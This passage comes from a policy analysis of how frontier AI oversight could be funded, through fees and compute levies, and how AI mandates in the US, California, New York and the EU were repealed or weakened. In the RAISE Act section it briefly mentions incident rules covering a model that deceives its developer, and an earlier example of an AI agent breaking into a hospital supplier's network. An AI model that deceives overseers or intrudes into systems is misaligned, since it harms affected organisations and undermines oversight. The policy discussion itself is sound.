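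Studies disagree about how this affected safety. Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Industry funding of the FDA*, found that approvals became faster without a significant rise in the share of drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. Withdrawals are rare, however, so they are a crude measure of safety. Olson (2008), in *The risk we bear*, found more reports of serious side effects for drugs that the FDA had reviewed faster. Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that approvals bunched just before the deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems once on the market. FDA staff had disputed the data behind an earlier version of that finding.

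None of these studies can fully separate the effects of the fees from those of the deadlines, because Congress introduced them together. But the fees alone don't easily explain the bunching. The FDA gets the application fee when the company applies, whether or not it approves the drug, so approving a drug in month ten instead of month eleven brings the agency no extra money, whereas the deadline does create pressure to decide. Faster approval also saved lives, because patients got useful drugs sooner. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that this benefit was considerably larger than the harm from unsafe drugs, even on pessimistic assumptions.

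Industry has the most influence over the FDA's fees when they come up for renewal. The FDA's authority to charge them expires every five years, next in September 2027, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its goals with the companies that pay. Congress receives the finished agreement shortly before the money runs out, so it has little room to reject the terms. An AI fee should not come with such a negotiation. The legislature can consult developers, like anyone else, about how to divide the cost without letting them bargain over how quickly officials must finish an investigation.

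Fees could lead DIGIT to go easy on the company that pays most of its costs, or to request a smaller budget to avoid complaints. They could not lead it to rush approvals, because it doesn't approve anything. It would help to cap any one developer's share and divide the rest of the cost among the others by formula. With six payers and a cap of 30%, no company could plausibly present itself as the office's main source of money. Officials who examine developers should also have no part in billing them, and a developer should owe the same amount whether or not an examination produces damaging findings.

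Fines should go to the state's general fund rather than to DIGIT. If DIGIT could keep the fines it levied, it would have a reason to look for violations when money was short, and companies would say so in court. A developer that commits a serious breach could reasonably pay for the investigation, provided an impartial body has first confirmed the breach.

The drug law also has a protection that New York lacks. The FDA may collect its fees only if Congress keeps its own spending on drug review above a minimum, which rises with inflation. This stops legislators from replacing public money with the industry's, and ensures that the agency always has some income that doesn't come from the companies. Covering perhaps a fifth of DIGIT's budget with public money would cost New York about $2 million a year. That money could pay for work that no registered developer should have to fund, such as reviewing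 incident reports from companies below the revenue threshold.

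## Levies on computing power and other AI taxes

A compute levy, unlike New York's fee, can raise more than the cost of supervision. No jurisdiction appears to have enacted one to pay for AI oversight. In 2026, members of Congress introduced several bills to tax AI, and Virginia now taxes the electricity that data centres use, but little or none of the money from these measures is meant for overseers.

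### Three reasons to tax AI

An AI tax can pay for oversight, discourage activity that endangers other people, or share AI's gains with people who own none of it. Faivre and Cen treat these as separate reasons because each calls for a different design. They also call for very different sums. Obernolte estimates that CAISI needs $100 million a year. Payroll taxes, which would shrink if AI replaced workers, should bring the US government $1.8 trillion in 2026, according to a Congressional Budget Office estimate in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*. A tax meant to discourage something has no revenue target. Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* points out that an AI tax that sharply reduces the use of AI leaves less to tax, while one that raises substantial revenue probably does little to slow AI down.

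Most of the 2026 proposals aim to share the gains from AI. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, S. 4825, would give the public a 50% stake in every AI company with more than $200 million in annual sales, through a one-time tax payable in stock. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% yearly dividend from the fund would pay each American more than $1,000. Roll Call (2026) considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

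The Sanders bill would also create a form of oversight through public ownership. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the public's shares and could block decisions that hurt Americans. But the commission would be a poor judge of a model that is both profitable and dangerous, because holding it back could reduce every voter's dividend.

Representative Greg Casar's bill, H.R. 10044, would tax large AI companies on the value of the tokens they sell or on their AI revenue, whichever is higher, at a rate that rises with unemployment. The money would pay for a new Work Protection Administration, which would create jobs in fields such as housing and child care, according to his office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). Senator Ron Wyden's staff have proposed a tax on data centres' gross receipts and asked for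 comments on how to spend it, though Wyden would give priority to people whom AI harms economically. Representative Andrea Salinas would charge data centres one cent per kilowatt-hour and expects to raise $1.76 billion a year, which could go to public lands, affordable housing and hazardous waste, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*.

### What to tax

A legislature that wants to tax AI could choose from at least six things to measure. The company that pays the tax may pass the cost on to its customers by raising prices, or to its suppliers by negotiating lower ones.

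| Basis | Who can measure it | Easiest way to avoid it | Who probably bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | The developer; outsiders only roughly | Under-report, or distil another company's model | Developers, then their customers |
| Chip-hours | Cloud providers, from their bills | Own the chips and under-report their use | Everyone who rents chips |
| Chip sales | Chipmakers and importers | Install the chips abroad | Chipmakers and buyers |
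| Electricity | Utilities, from their meters | Build in another state | Data centres, then everyone who uses them |
| Tokens | The developer's billing system | Redefine the token, or use the model in-house | Customers |
| Revenue | Accountants | Bundle AI with other products | Customers and shareholders |

Training FLOP is the best unit for an oversight levy, because developers already have to calculate it to check whether they exceed the legal threshold. Chip-hours are easier to audit, but the amount of computation done in an hour varies a lot. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a model much smaller than those at the frontier, records 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP in about 88,000 hours on B200 chips, or 5.2 × 10^18 an hour. An older H100 running at 40% of its peak performs 1.4 × 10^18 an hour. A flat hourly charge would therefore cost the H100 user more than three times as much for the same training,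 unless the law adjusted for chip speed.

A tax on chip sales would have the fewest taxpayers, and some of it might come out of the chipmaker's profits. But it would also fall on hospitals and weather forecasters that train nothing dangerous. Electricity is the easiest to meter, but *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts energy at only 2 to 6% of the cost of developing a frontier model. An electricity tax would also reward efficient chips, and the amount owed would depend very little on what a model can do.

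Developers already count tokens to bill their largest customers, according to an op-ed in The American Prospect. But the developer's software determines what counts as a token. If a company changed its software so that each token covered eight characters instead of four, the same answer would contain half as many tokens. Casar told the newsletter DealBook that this is why his bill uses the higher of tokens and revenue, according to an extract on TaxProf Blog. For oversight, a worse fault is that a token tax misses the training of new models, as Faivre and Cen point out. It would also miss a model that a company uses only internally.

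A levy on AI revenue requires no technical measurement, but someone has to decide which revenue comes from AI. Faivre and Cen suggest counting revenue from whatever a company markets as AI, which would at least discourage companies from exaggerating the role of AI in their products.

### Raising $100 million from training

Suppose the developers covered by a law carry out 5 × 10^27 FLOP of training a year and the government wants $100 million from them. Measured in units of 10^20 FLOP, that is 50 million units, so the rate is

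$100 million ÷ 50 million = $2 per 10^20 FLOP.

The levy on a run of 10^27 FLOP, or ten million units, is $20 million. At the 2024 price of about $70 million per 10^26 FLOP, the computing for that run would cost $700 million, so the levy adds roughly 3%.

Rental prices have since risen, even though newer chips do more work per dollar of purchase price. In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, the median posted price for the newest group of chips rises from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. At the speed recorded in *Thomson*, a 10^27 run would take about 190 million chip-hours and cost $1.05 billion, and the levy would add 1.9%. Large developers negotiate prices below the posted ones, and few keep their chips busy enough to reach that speed. If a developer paid half the posted price, the levy would add 3.8%. If it paid the full price but got only 40% of peak speed,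 the levy would add 1.2%.

The volume of computing is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's estimates for the five leading developers add up to the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. At 40% of peak speed, those chips could perform 7.7 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 for research and development, and in 2024 most of its research and development computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. The table uses four volumes, in this order: the assumed 5 × 10^27 FLOP, a tenth of the five developers' capacity (a guess at the amount used for final training runs), half of that capacity, and all of it.

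| What the levy covers | FLOP a year | Rate per 10^20 FLOP | Charge on a 10^27 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed training | 5 × 10^27 | $2.00 | $20 million |
| A tenth of capacity | 7.7 × 10^27 | $1.30 | $13 million |
| Half of capacity | 3.9 × 10^28 | $0.26 | $2.6 million |
| All capacity | 7.7 × 10^28 | $0.13 | $1.3 million |

A levy on all the developers' computing could therefore be tiny and still pay for oversight. It would also avoid arguments about whether a job was training, an experiment or customer service, but auditors would have to check far more activity.

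Revenue from a fixed rate would soon stop matching the overseer's budget. If the covered total grew fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI gives for frontier training compute, a levy of $2 per unit would raise $500 million in the second year and $2.5 billion in the third. Revenue could also fall short, because postponing one 10^27 run would remove a fifth of the first year's total. The government could avoid both problems by resetting the rate each year to the oversight budget divided by the previous year's total compute. The levy would then be a supervisory fee, divided among companies according to their compute.

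The burden of a fixed rate also depends on the price of computing. If the price of a 10^26 run fell to half its 2024 level, a levy of $2 per unit would add nearly 6%, and at a tenth of that level it would add 29%. Prices have not yet fallen as many people expected, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes clusters of chips as hard to find for rent. A levy set as a percentage of what the developer pays for computing would adjust automatically, but a company that trains on its own chips makes no such payment to tax.

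The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) would tax the largest operators, perhaps those with $25 billion or more in data-centre assets, on their actual receipts or on a total based on their costs, whichever was higher. The tax office would calculate that total by adding up part of the cost of the buildings and equipment, the year's rent, wages and electricity, and a profit margin. If Google's costs for a data centre came to $1 billion and the margin was 10%, a 2% tax would be at least $22 million even if Google sold nothing from it. Accountants already do similar calculations when two branches of a multinational trade with each other.

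### The jump at the threshold

A levy needs a lower limit, or every university with a few chips would have to file a return. If the limit is 10^26 FLOP and the levy then applies to the whole run, a developer that goes 1% over owes $2.02 million, so some developers would stop just short of the limit to owe nothing.

Charging only for the excess over 10^26 removes the jump, but the rate has to rise to bring in the same amount. If the 5 × 10^27 consists of ten equal runs, the first 10^26 of each run is exempt, or 10^27 in all, and the rate becomes $2.50.

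| Size of run | Whole run charged at $2 | Excess charged at $2.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9 × 10^25 | $0 | $0 |
| 1.01 × 10^26 | $2.02 million | $25,000 |
| 5 × 10^26 | $10 million | $10 million |
| 10^27 | $20 million | $22.5 million |

Each allowance is worth $2.5 million, so a company that trained several models would want an allowance for each. The law should give each corporate group a single allowance a year. Even then, some developers would stay below 10^26 to avoid the reporting duties that begin there, which probably matter more to them than $25,000.

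### Whether taxing compute is a mistake

The best-known argument against a compute tax comes from Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, a Brookings article. They compare it to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Computing power is something businesses use to make other things, and a tax on it discourages the investment that would make everyone richer. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. The article states that Anthropic had no input.)

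In the working paper behind the article, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) rely on a result that the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved in 1971. Under certain conditions, a government that needs revenue should tax final consumption rather than what firms use in production. If a bank uses AI to detect fraud, for example, a compute tax makes the bank's service more expensive, which raises costs for the shops that use it. The bank may also go back to a worse method of catching fraud just because that method is untaxed. A tax on a household's chatbot subscription has neither effect. Korinek and Lockwood therefore accept token taxes on consumers, with an exemption for businesses, but would keep compute taxes in reserve for as long as people remain the main consumers.

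They reverse that advice for a hypothetical later economy in which AI systems own most of the capital and reinvest nearly all they earn. Little would then reach human consumers, so a consumption tax would raise little. The government would have to take a share of the AI systems' capital each year, like someone harvesting a growing tree. Taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model the best rate is

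τ = 1 − β,

where β is how much people value consumption next year compared with the same consumption this year. If β is 0.96, the government should take 4% a year. The answer doesn't depend on how productive the AI is, though it does in a more general version, where a plausible set of numbers gives 11%.

Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* takes up the steel comparison and adds two arguments. The first is that governments tax cigarettes to make people smoke less, but computing is not a vice, and making it more expensive would slow medicine and engineering along with everything else. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo makes a similar point about drug discovery and weather forecasting, according to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026). Reason Foundation's second argument is that nobody knows whether AI will replace enough workers to justify rewriting the tax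 code.

These are good arguments against a large tax that pays for a basic income, but much weaker ones against a 2% charge on the biggest training runs. Such a charge would barely affect the bank, and the alternative is to pay overseers from income tax, which discourages work and saving. If a government has to hire testers because developers train frontier models, charging for the testers also makes the price of training reflect more of its cost. Reason's doubts about forecasts don't apply here, since the testers already have more work than they can manage.

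### Charging for danger

A tax designed to discourage dangerous training should equal a run's expected harm to everyone else. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If a training run of 10^27 operations raises the chance of one by one in a million, the tax should be $1 million. It should be $100 million if the run raises the chance by one in ten thousand, and $10 billion if by one in a hundred. Nobody knows which of these probabilities is closest to the truth. Faivre and Cen call such probabilities inherently speculative. For the risks of very large models, they suggest a tax on unusually high profits, which raises money from developers without trying to price the danger.

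Compute is also a bad measure of harm at the margin. A developer that used another 10^25 FLOP to train its model to refuse requests for weapons would owe $200,000 more. Exempting safety training would help at first, but developers would learn to describe most of their training as safety work.

Sammet and Wale, in an entry for an AI governance hackathon, proposed a tax heavy enough to slow progress towards human-level AI. The tax is based on the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data, which makes it close to a compute levy. In their example, a model the size of GPT-3 would owe $1 billion, about 200 times what they thought its training cost, and a small model that detects skin cancer would owe very little. They chose a rate that stays constant as models grow, so that a developer could not save money by training in several short stages. A steeply rising rate would also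 be more vulnerable to technical advances. If a new method halved the parameters needed for a dangerous model, the tax on that model would halve under a constant rate but might fall to almost nothing under a steep one.

A reader objected to their comparison with carbon taxes. A price per tonne makes sense for carbon because a thousand motorists do roughly a thousand times the damage of one, but most of the danger from AI might come from a single run by the first company to reach some capability. If a tax led nine developers to train smaller models but the tenth went ahead, it would achieve little. A legislature that believes a particular run is too dangerous should forbid it.

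Companies might also treat the charge as permission. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) that parents at Israeli day-care centres collected their children late more often after the centres began fining them for it. AI companies' lawyers know the difference between a tax and a licence, but an executive under pressure might still argue that the company has already paid for the risk. The law should state that paying the levy satisfies no safety duty. It should also avoid discounts for good scores on safety tests, an option that Faivre and Cen discuss with some caution, because halving a $20 million levy would give a company a $10 million incentive to train its model for the test.

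### Training somewhere else

A developer can train a model in one place and sell it everywhere. If California charged only for training inside the state, a company in San Francisco could train in Texas and owe nothing. If California also charged for training in Texas, the company could sue, because the Supreme Court allows a state to tax only a fair share of interstate business. The federal government is therefore better placed to impose a compute levy, because it could charge American developers wherever they train and foreign developers that sell covered models in the United States.

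ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) warns that a compute tax would push investment abroad. Leddy reports that Tax Foundation analysts worry Wyden's proposals would also do this, because they leave out data centres in other countries. Wyden's staff have not decided how to treat foreign data centres, although they want to tax services from data centres in space. The warning is reasonable for a heavy tax, but a levy that adds $20 million to a billion-dollar training run is unlikely to decide where a company builds. Electricity prices, export controls and how quickly it can connect to the grid all matter more.

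Gross-receipts taxes are more dangerous for businesses with thin margins. A 3% tax would take the entire profit of an operator that keeps $3 of every $100 in revenue. Michel (2026) warns in *Senator Wyden's AI Tax* that Wyden's version could push data-centre tax rates above 100%.

### Getting the money through Congress and to the overseer

Congress could pass a levy through budget reconciliation, which avoids the filibuster. Both chambers first adopt a budget resolution that requires certain committees to change revenue or spending by set amounts. The committees draft the changes, and the Senate limits debate on the resulting bill to 20 hours, so it can pass with 51 votes, or 50 plus the vice president's. The president must still sign it.

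Under reconciliation, any senator can object to a provision that has only an incidental effect on the budget, and keeping it then takes 60 votes. A levy of $2 per 10^20 FLOP would survive an objection, and several years of funding for CAISI probably would too. A duty to report incidents, or a power to suspend a model, almost certainly would not. A narrow majority could therefore use reconciliation to create a well-funded office that still had to ask developers for permission to test their models.

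A law that earmarks the levy's revenue for oversight must also authorise the office to spend it. Otherwise the office will have to wait for a yearly appropriation while the money accumulates. Congress can grant spending authority for several years at once, as it did in a 2022 reconciliation law that gave the Internal Revenue Service about $80 billion, although later Congresses took back a large part of that money. For an AI overseer, the best arrangement is to earmark the levy up to a fixed amount and send the rest to the general budget, because an office whose funding grew with the levy would have a reason to welcome larger training runs.

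### Virginia and the other near misses

Virginia has enacted the tax closest to a levy on computing power. From 1 July 2026 until 1 July 2028, data-centre operators owe 1.1 cents for every kilowatt-hour they use, whether they buy the electricity or generate it. Bloomberg Tax's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers* (2026) describes the tax as the settlement of a dispute among the state's Democratic leaders. Some senators had wanted to repeal the industry's sales-tax exemption, but it stayed. Wingfield (2026), in *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*, expects the electricity tax to raise up to $1.2 billion over its two years.

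Virginia's tax treats training a frontier model the same as storing photographs, and none of the revenue would pay for examining the model. On Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's computing at the end of 2025 drew about 1.1 kilowatts for each H100 equivalent. At that power draw and 40% of peak speed, a training run of 10^27 operations would use about 760 million kilowatt-hours, and the tax would be about $8 million. That is two-fifths of the $20 million in the example above.

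Alberta's planned levy is closer to a tax on computing itself. It will charge 2% on hardware at data centres of at least 75 megawatts from 31 December 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alberta to Impose 2% Levy on Hardware at Data Centers* (2025). An H100 costs about $30,000 according to *GATE* (2025), so the levy on one would be about $600. But operators can subtract the levy from their provincial corporate tax, so a sufficiently profitable data centre pays nothing extra (BLG, 2025). Industry executives told Hemmadi (2025) that the plan could still put investors off. IBFD (2025) describes a Finnish proposal to move data centres from an electricity tax of 0.05 cents per kilowatt-hour to the general rate of 2.24 cents, about 45 times as high.

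The Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) sends the first $600 million raised each year to the state's general fund. The tax raises that much when operators use about 55 billion kilowatt-hours. The state refunds any revenue above $600 million, less the cost of collection, to operators the following year in proportion to what they paid. If the tax raised $750 million, the refund would be nearly $150 million, more than Obernolte thinks CAISI needs.

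## How mandates have been repealed, narrowed and overridden

An oversight office needs duties to enforce, however it is funded, and governments have already withdrawn or weakened several that they placed on AI developers. Some of these changes required only one signature, while others needed a legislature's agreement and would be harder to undo.

### The federal reporting duty

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, created the first federal reporting duty for frontier developers. It directed the Commerce Department to require regular reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The company had to describe the training and its security, state who held the weights, and provide its safety test results. Anyone acquiring a very large computing cluster had to report its location and capacity.

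An executive order instructs federal officials and cannot by itself bind private companies. Biden's order therefore relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry towards national defence. One section lets the government demand information from companies about the country's industrial capacity, and the Commerce Department had long used it to survey manufacturers. Critics objected that Biden was using an emergency law to regulate an industry Congress had chosen not to regulate. Defenders replied that asking who is training powerful models, and how well they guard them, is an ordinary industrial survey when the product has military uses. The defenders seem to have been right about the reports, since companies had to provide information but were not forbidden to train or release models.

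In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule to make the reports routine. Each quarter, a company would tell the department if it had carried out a training run above the threshold or planned one within six months. The company would then have 30 days to answer a list of questions. Commerce expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies. The department had not issued a final version when President Trump took office.

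Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The Republican platform had promised the repeal, saying the order hindered innovation, and the White House called its requirements needlessly burdensome. Three days later he signed a second order directing agencies to review everything they had done under the first, and the proposed rule went no further.

A finished rule would have been harder to remove, because Commerce would normally have had to propose the repeal, take comments and give reasons a court could review. But Congress can cancel a recent rule by a simple majority under the Congressional Review Act, and the relevant part of the Defense Production Act was due to lapse in September 2025 unless Congress renewed it. By 2026 the same administration was getting early access to models through CAISI's voluntary agreements, so it evidently wanted some of the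 same information, but it no longer had a rule requiring companies to provide it.

### California's veto and the law that followed

SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have regulated what developers do as well as what they disclose. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have been barred from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They would also have had to be able to shut down any covered model completely.

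Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people would use a model, and would hold a large system doing trivial tasks to the same strict standards as one making critical decisions. Wiener responded that the veto left companies that build extremely powerful technology under no binding restrictions. Newsom then convened an expert group, which produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, and he signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025.

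| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No minimum standard |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Cloud providers | Must identify customers able to train a covered model | No requirement |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
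| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

SB 53 allows much smaller penalties than SB 1047 would have. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of $100 million, though only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat. SB 53 allows $1 million. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 still required yearly audits starting in 2030, but the legislature removed them before the final vote.

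Newsom's objection to judging models by size applies equally to SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold and reserves its heavier duties for large companies, so its coverage can hardly explain why he signed it. He more likely signed it because it requires developers to explain how they manage risk but lets them decide whether to release a model. His point about a false sense of security also applies less to a disclosure law, because missing a dangerous small model doesn't imply that the model was approved.

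### New York's Act before and after its amendment

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she had complained that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments brought the Act close to California's law, so a developer could largely follow one set of rules in both states.

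| | Passed in June 2025 | Amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the heavier duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Distilled models | Covered if distillation cost at least $5 million | No separate rule |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
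| Harm the law addresses | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

It is less clear whether the audit requirement survived until June. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* lists a yearly independent audit with a published summary. But that account mixes the June text with terms Hochul had just negotiated, and the audit may come from an earlier draft. The amended Act doesn't require an audit.

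The definition of an incident also changed, which may matter more than the fines. Under the June text, a developer had to report events that gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, including the theft of a model's weights or a model acting on its own. The amended Act generally requires a report only after a death or injury, except where a model deceives its developer. The agent that broke into a hospital supplier's network in the earlier example would have been much easier to classify under the June text.

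The tenfold cut in fines probably changed little for the largest developers. In the earlier example, where hiding an incident was worth $50 million, neither a $10 million fine nor a $30 million one would have deterred the developer. The higher fines would have mattered more to a developer with revenue just above $500 million.

In return, the amendment set up the office now called DIGIT, made large developers register with it and pay for it, and required quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. It also gave the Department of Financial Services a general power to write rules. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that California's law does not give its overseeing agency this power. But the department could not easily write a rule restoring the ban on releasing a dangerous model, because the legislature had just removed that ban.

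The state cannot enforce the Act until January 2027, a delay that Morrison Foerster counts as a third change alongside the new coverage test and the lower fines.

### What Europe postponed

The European Union has delayed much larger parts of its AI Act, which takes effect in stages, but not the duties on frontier models. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems. These are AI systems used in sensitive fields or built into products that already need safety approval.

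| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in fields such as hiring, credit and policing | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products such as toys and lifts | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine those developers | August 2026 | Unchanged |

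Providers of image and text generators already on the market also got some extra months to mark their output as AI-generated in machine-readable form.

The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards telling companies how to comply were late, and several member states had not yet appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules. Companies would have had to prepare for inspections without knowing what inspectors would check. Civil rights groups replied that people turned down for a job or a loan because of faulty software would go unprotected for another 16 months, and that the delay rewarded companies that had not prepared.

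The duties on general-purpose models probably survived because they were already in force and the Code of Practice explained how to meet them. They also apply to only a few developers, most of them foreign, while the high-risk rules would have applied to thousands of European businesses.

A postponed law is easier to replace because nobody has yet come to rely on it. Colorado passed an Act in 2024 to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. The state delayed the start from February to June 2026, then replaced the Act in May, before it took effect, with a weaker law based on giving people notice. By then, Elon Musk's company xAI and the federal government were suing to block the original Act.

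### The December 2025 order against state laws

The federal government joined that lawsuit as part of a wider campaign against state AI laws. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, usually requires a statute or a regulation that a statute authorises. Republicans in Congress had tried to pass such a statute in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to strip a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* reports that a second attempt to attach preemption to unrelated legislation also failed.

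Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed federal agencies to put pressure on the states, because it couldn't cancel state laws itself. The Justice Department was to set up a task force to sue states, and Commerce was to list "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when the federal law against deceptive practices displaces state rules. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a new federal reporting and disclosure standard that would displace conflicting state laws.

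The task force existed by January, but in the spring National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* described Commerce's list and both commissions' work as stalled. In July the FTC asked for comments on a statement that federal law implicitly overrides a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, told the FTC that the agency had no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

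#### Lawsuits

xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) sets out its main arguments: the law forced xAI to change what its model Grok says, which violated the company's freedom of speech, and it regulated business far outside Colorado. The Justice Department intervened two weeks later with a different claim. It argued that the law denied people equal protection, because companies had to prevent unintended discrimination but could still discriminate to promote diversity (CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law*). Colorado replaced the law before the court ruled on either argument. In August the department backed xAI again, this time against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, as Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over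 Minnesota nudify ban*, reported.

Neither state's law concerned catastrophic risk. The equal-protection argument does not obviously apply to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which do not deal with discrimination, but xAI's two arguments could be used against both.

The argument about business in other states is the weaker one. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, even though nearly all the farmers it affected were in other states. The free-speech argument is more serious because in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and misinformation. A developer could argue that requiring a frontier AI framework likewise forces it to express opinions about what counts as a dangerous model. California could answer that it is asking for facts about a product's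 safety, which governments often require companies to disclose.

#### Broadband money

The funding threat influenced legislators more than the lawsuits did, even though the government had not carried it out. The order made states with onerous AI laws ineligible for their share of about $21 billion, the amount left in a $42.45 billion federal broadband programme after the cost of building networks.

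Missouri expected $900 million, nearly 90 times what New York has set aside to implement the RAISE Act. In April, some Missouri lawmakers hesitated over a bill on liability for AI harms because they feared losing the money. Louisiana legislators dropped or stopped work on four bills after the governor's office told them the White House opposed the bills, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI Bill Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026).

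States did not know which laws would cost them the money. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the agency in charge, was due to publish its definition in March but postponed it. Its chief of staff said the restriction would target only "a handful of states", while House Democrats called the condition unlawful because Congress had already granted the money (Roth, 2026, *Broadband Breakfast*). In September the agency directed part of the $21 billion to connecting more homes and businesses. At the end of that month, six senators from both parties were still asking for guidance on the rest (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*).

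The uncertainty probably made the threat more effective, since a cautious legislator had to assume that any AI bill might count. It also kept the condition out of court for longer, because a state that has not lost any money has less to sue over.

In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed a frontier AI bill much like California's law, and it passed a state House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). Fiefia later defeated a sitting senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to introduce the bill again.

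New York completed its amendment in March and Illinois enacted its law in July, even though the order was in force. The pressure seems to have worked best in Republican states that had not yet legislated, where lawmakers had the most reason to avoid a quarrel with the president.

### The federal bills

Congress could override state AI laws, which the order could not do. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers for other people's illegal use of their products. States would keep their general fraud laws and their laws to protect children and consumers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). The most detailed proposals came from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and their terms have changed twice.

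| | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act, July | Trahan's November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Those that specifically regulate the development of AI models | Duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Only those less protective than the federal law |
| How long | Three years | No expiry date | Full text not released |

The June draft's three-year limit was meant to keep Congress involved as the technology changed, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Great American AI Act Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The draft would have adopted the main ideas of the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as national standards. It would also have overridden California's AB 2013, on training data, and part of a California law on labelling AI-generated content.

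The July bill is narrower in subject but permanent. AB 2013 would probably survive because its disclosures do not concern catastrophic risk. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, acknowledges that the sponsors aim the clause at the three state frontier laws. States would lose the power to write such laws, but their attorneys general could still receive developers' reports and sue over violations of the federal rules.

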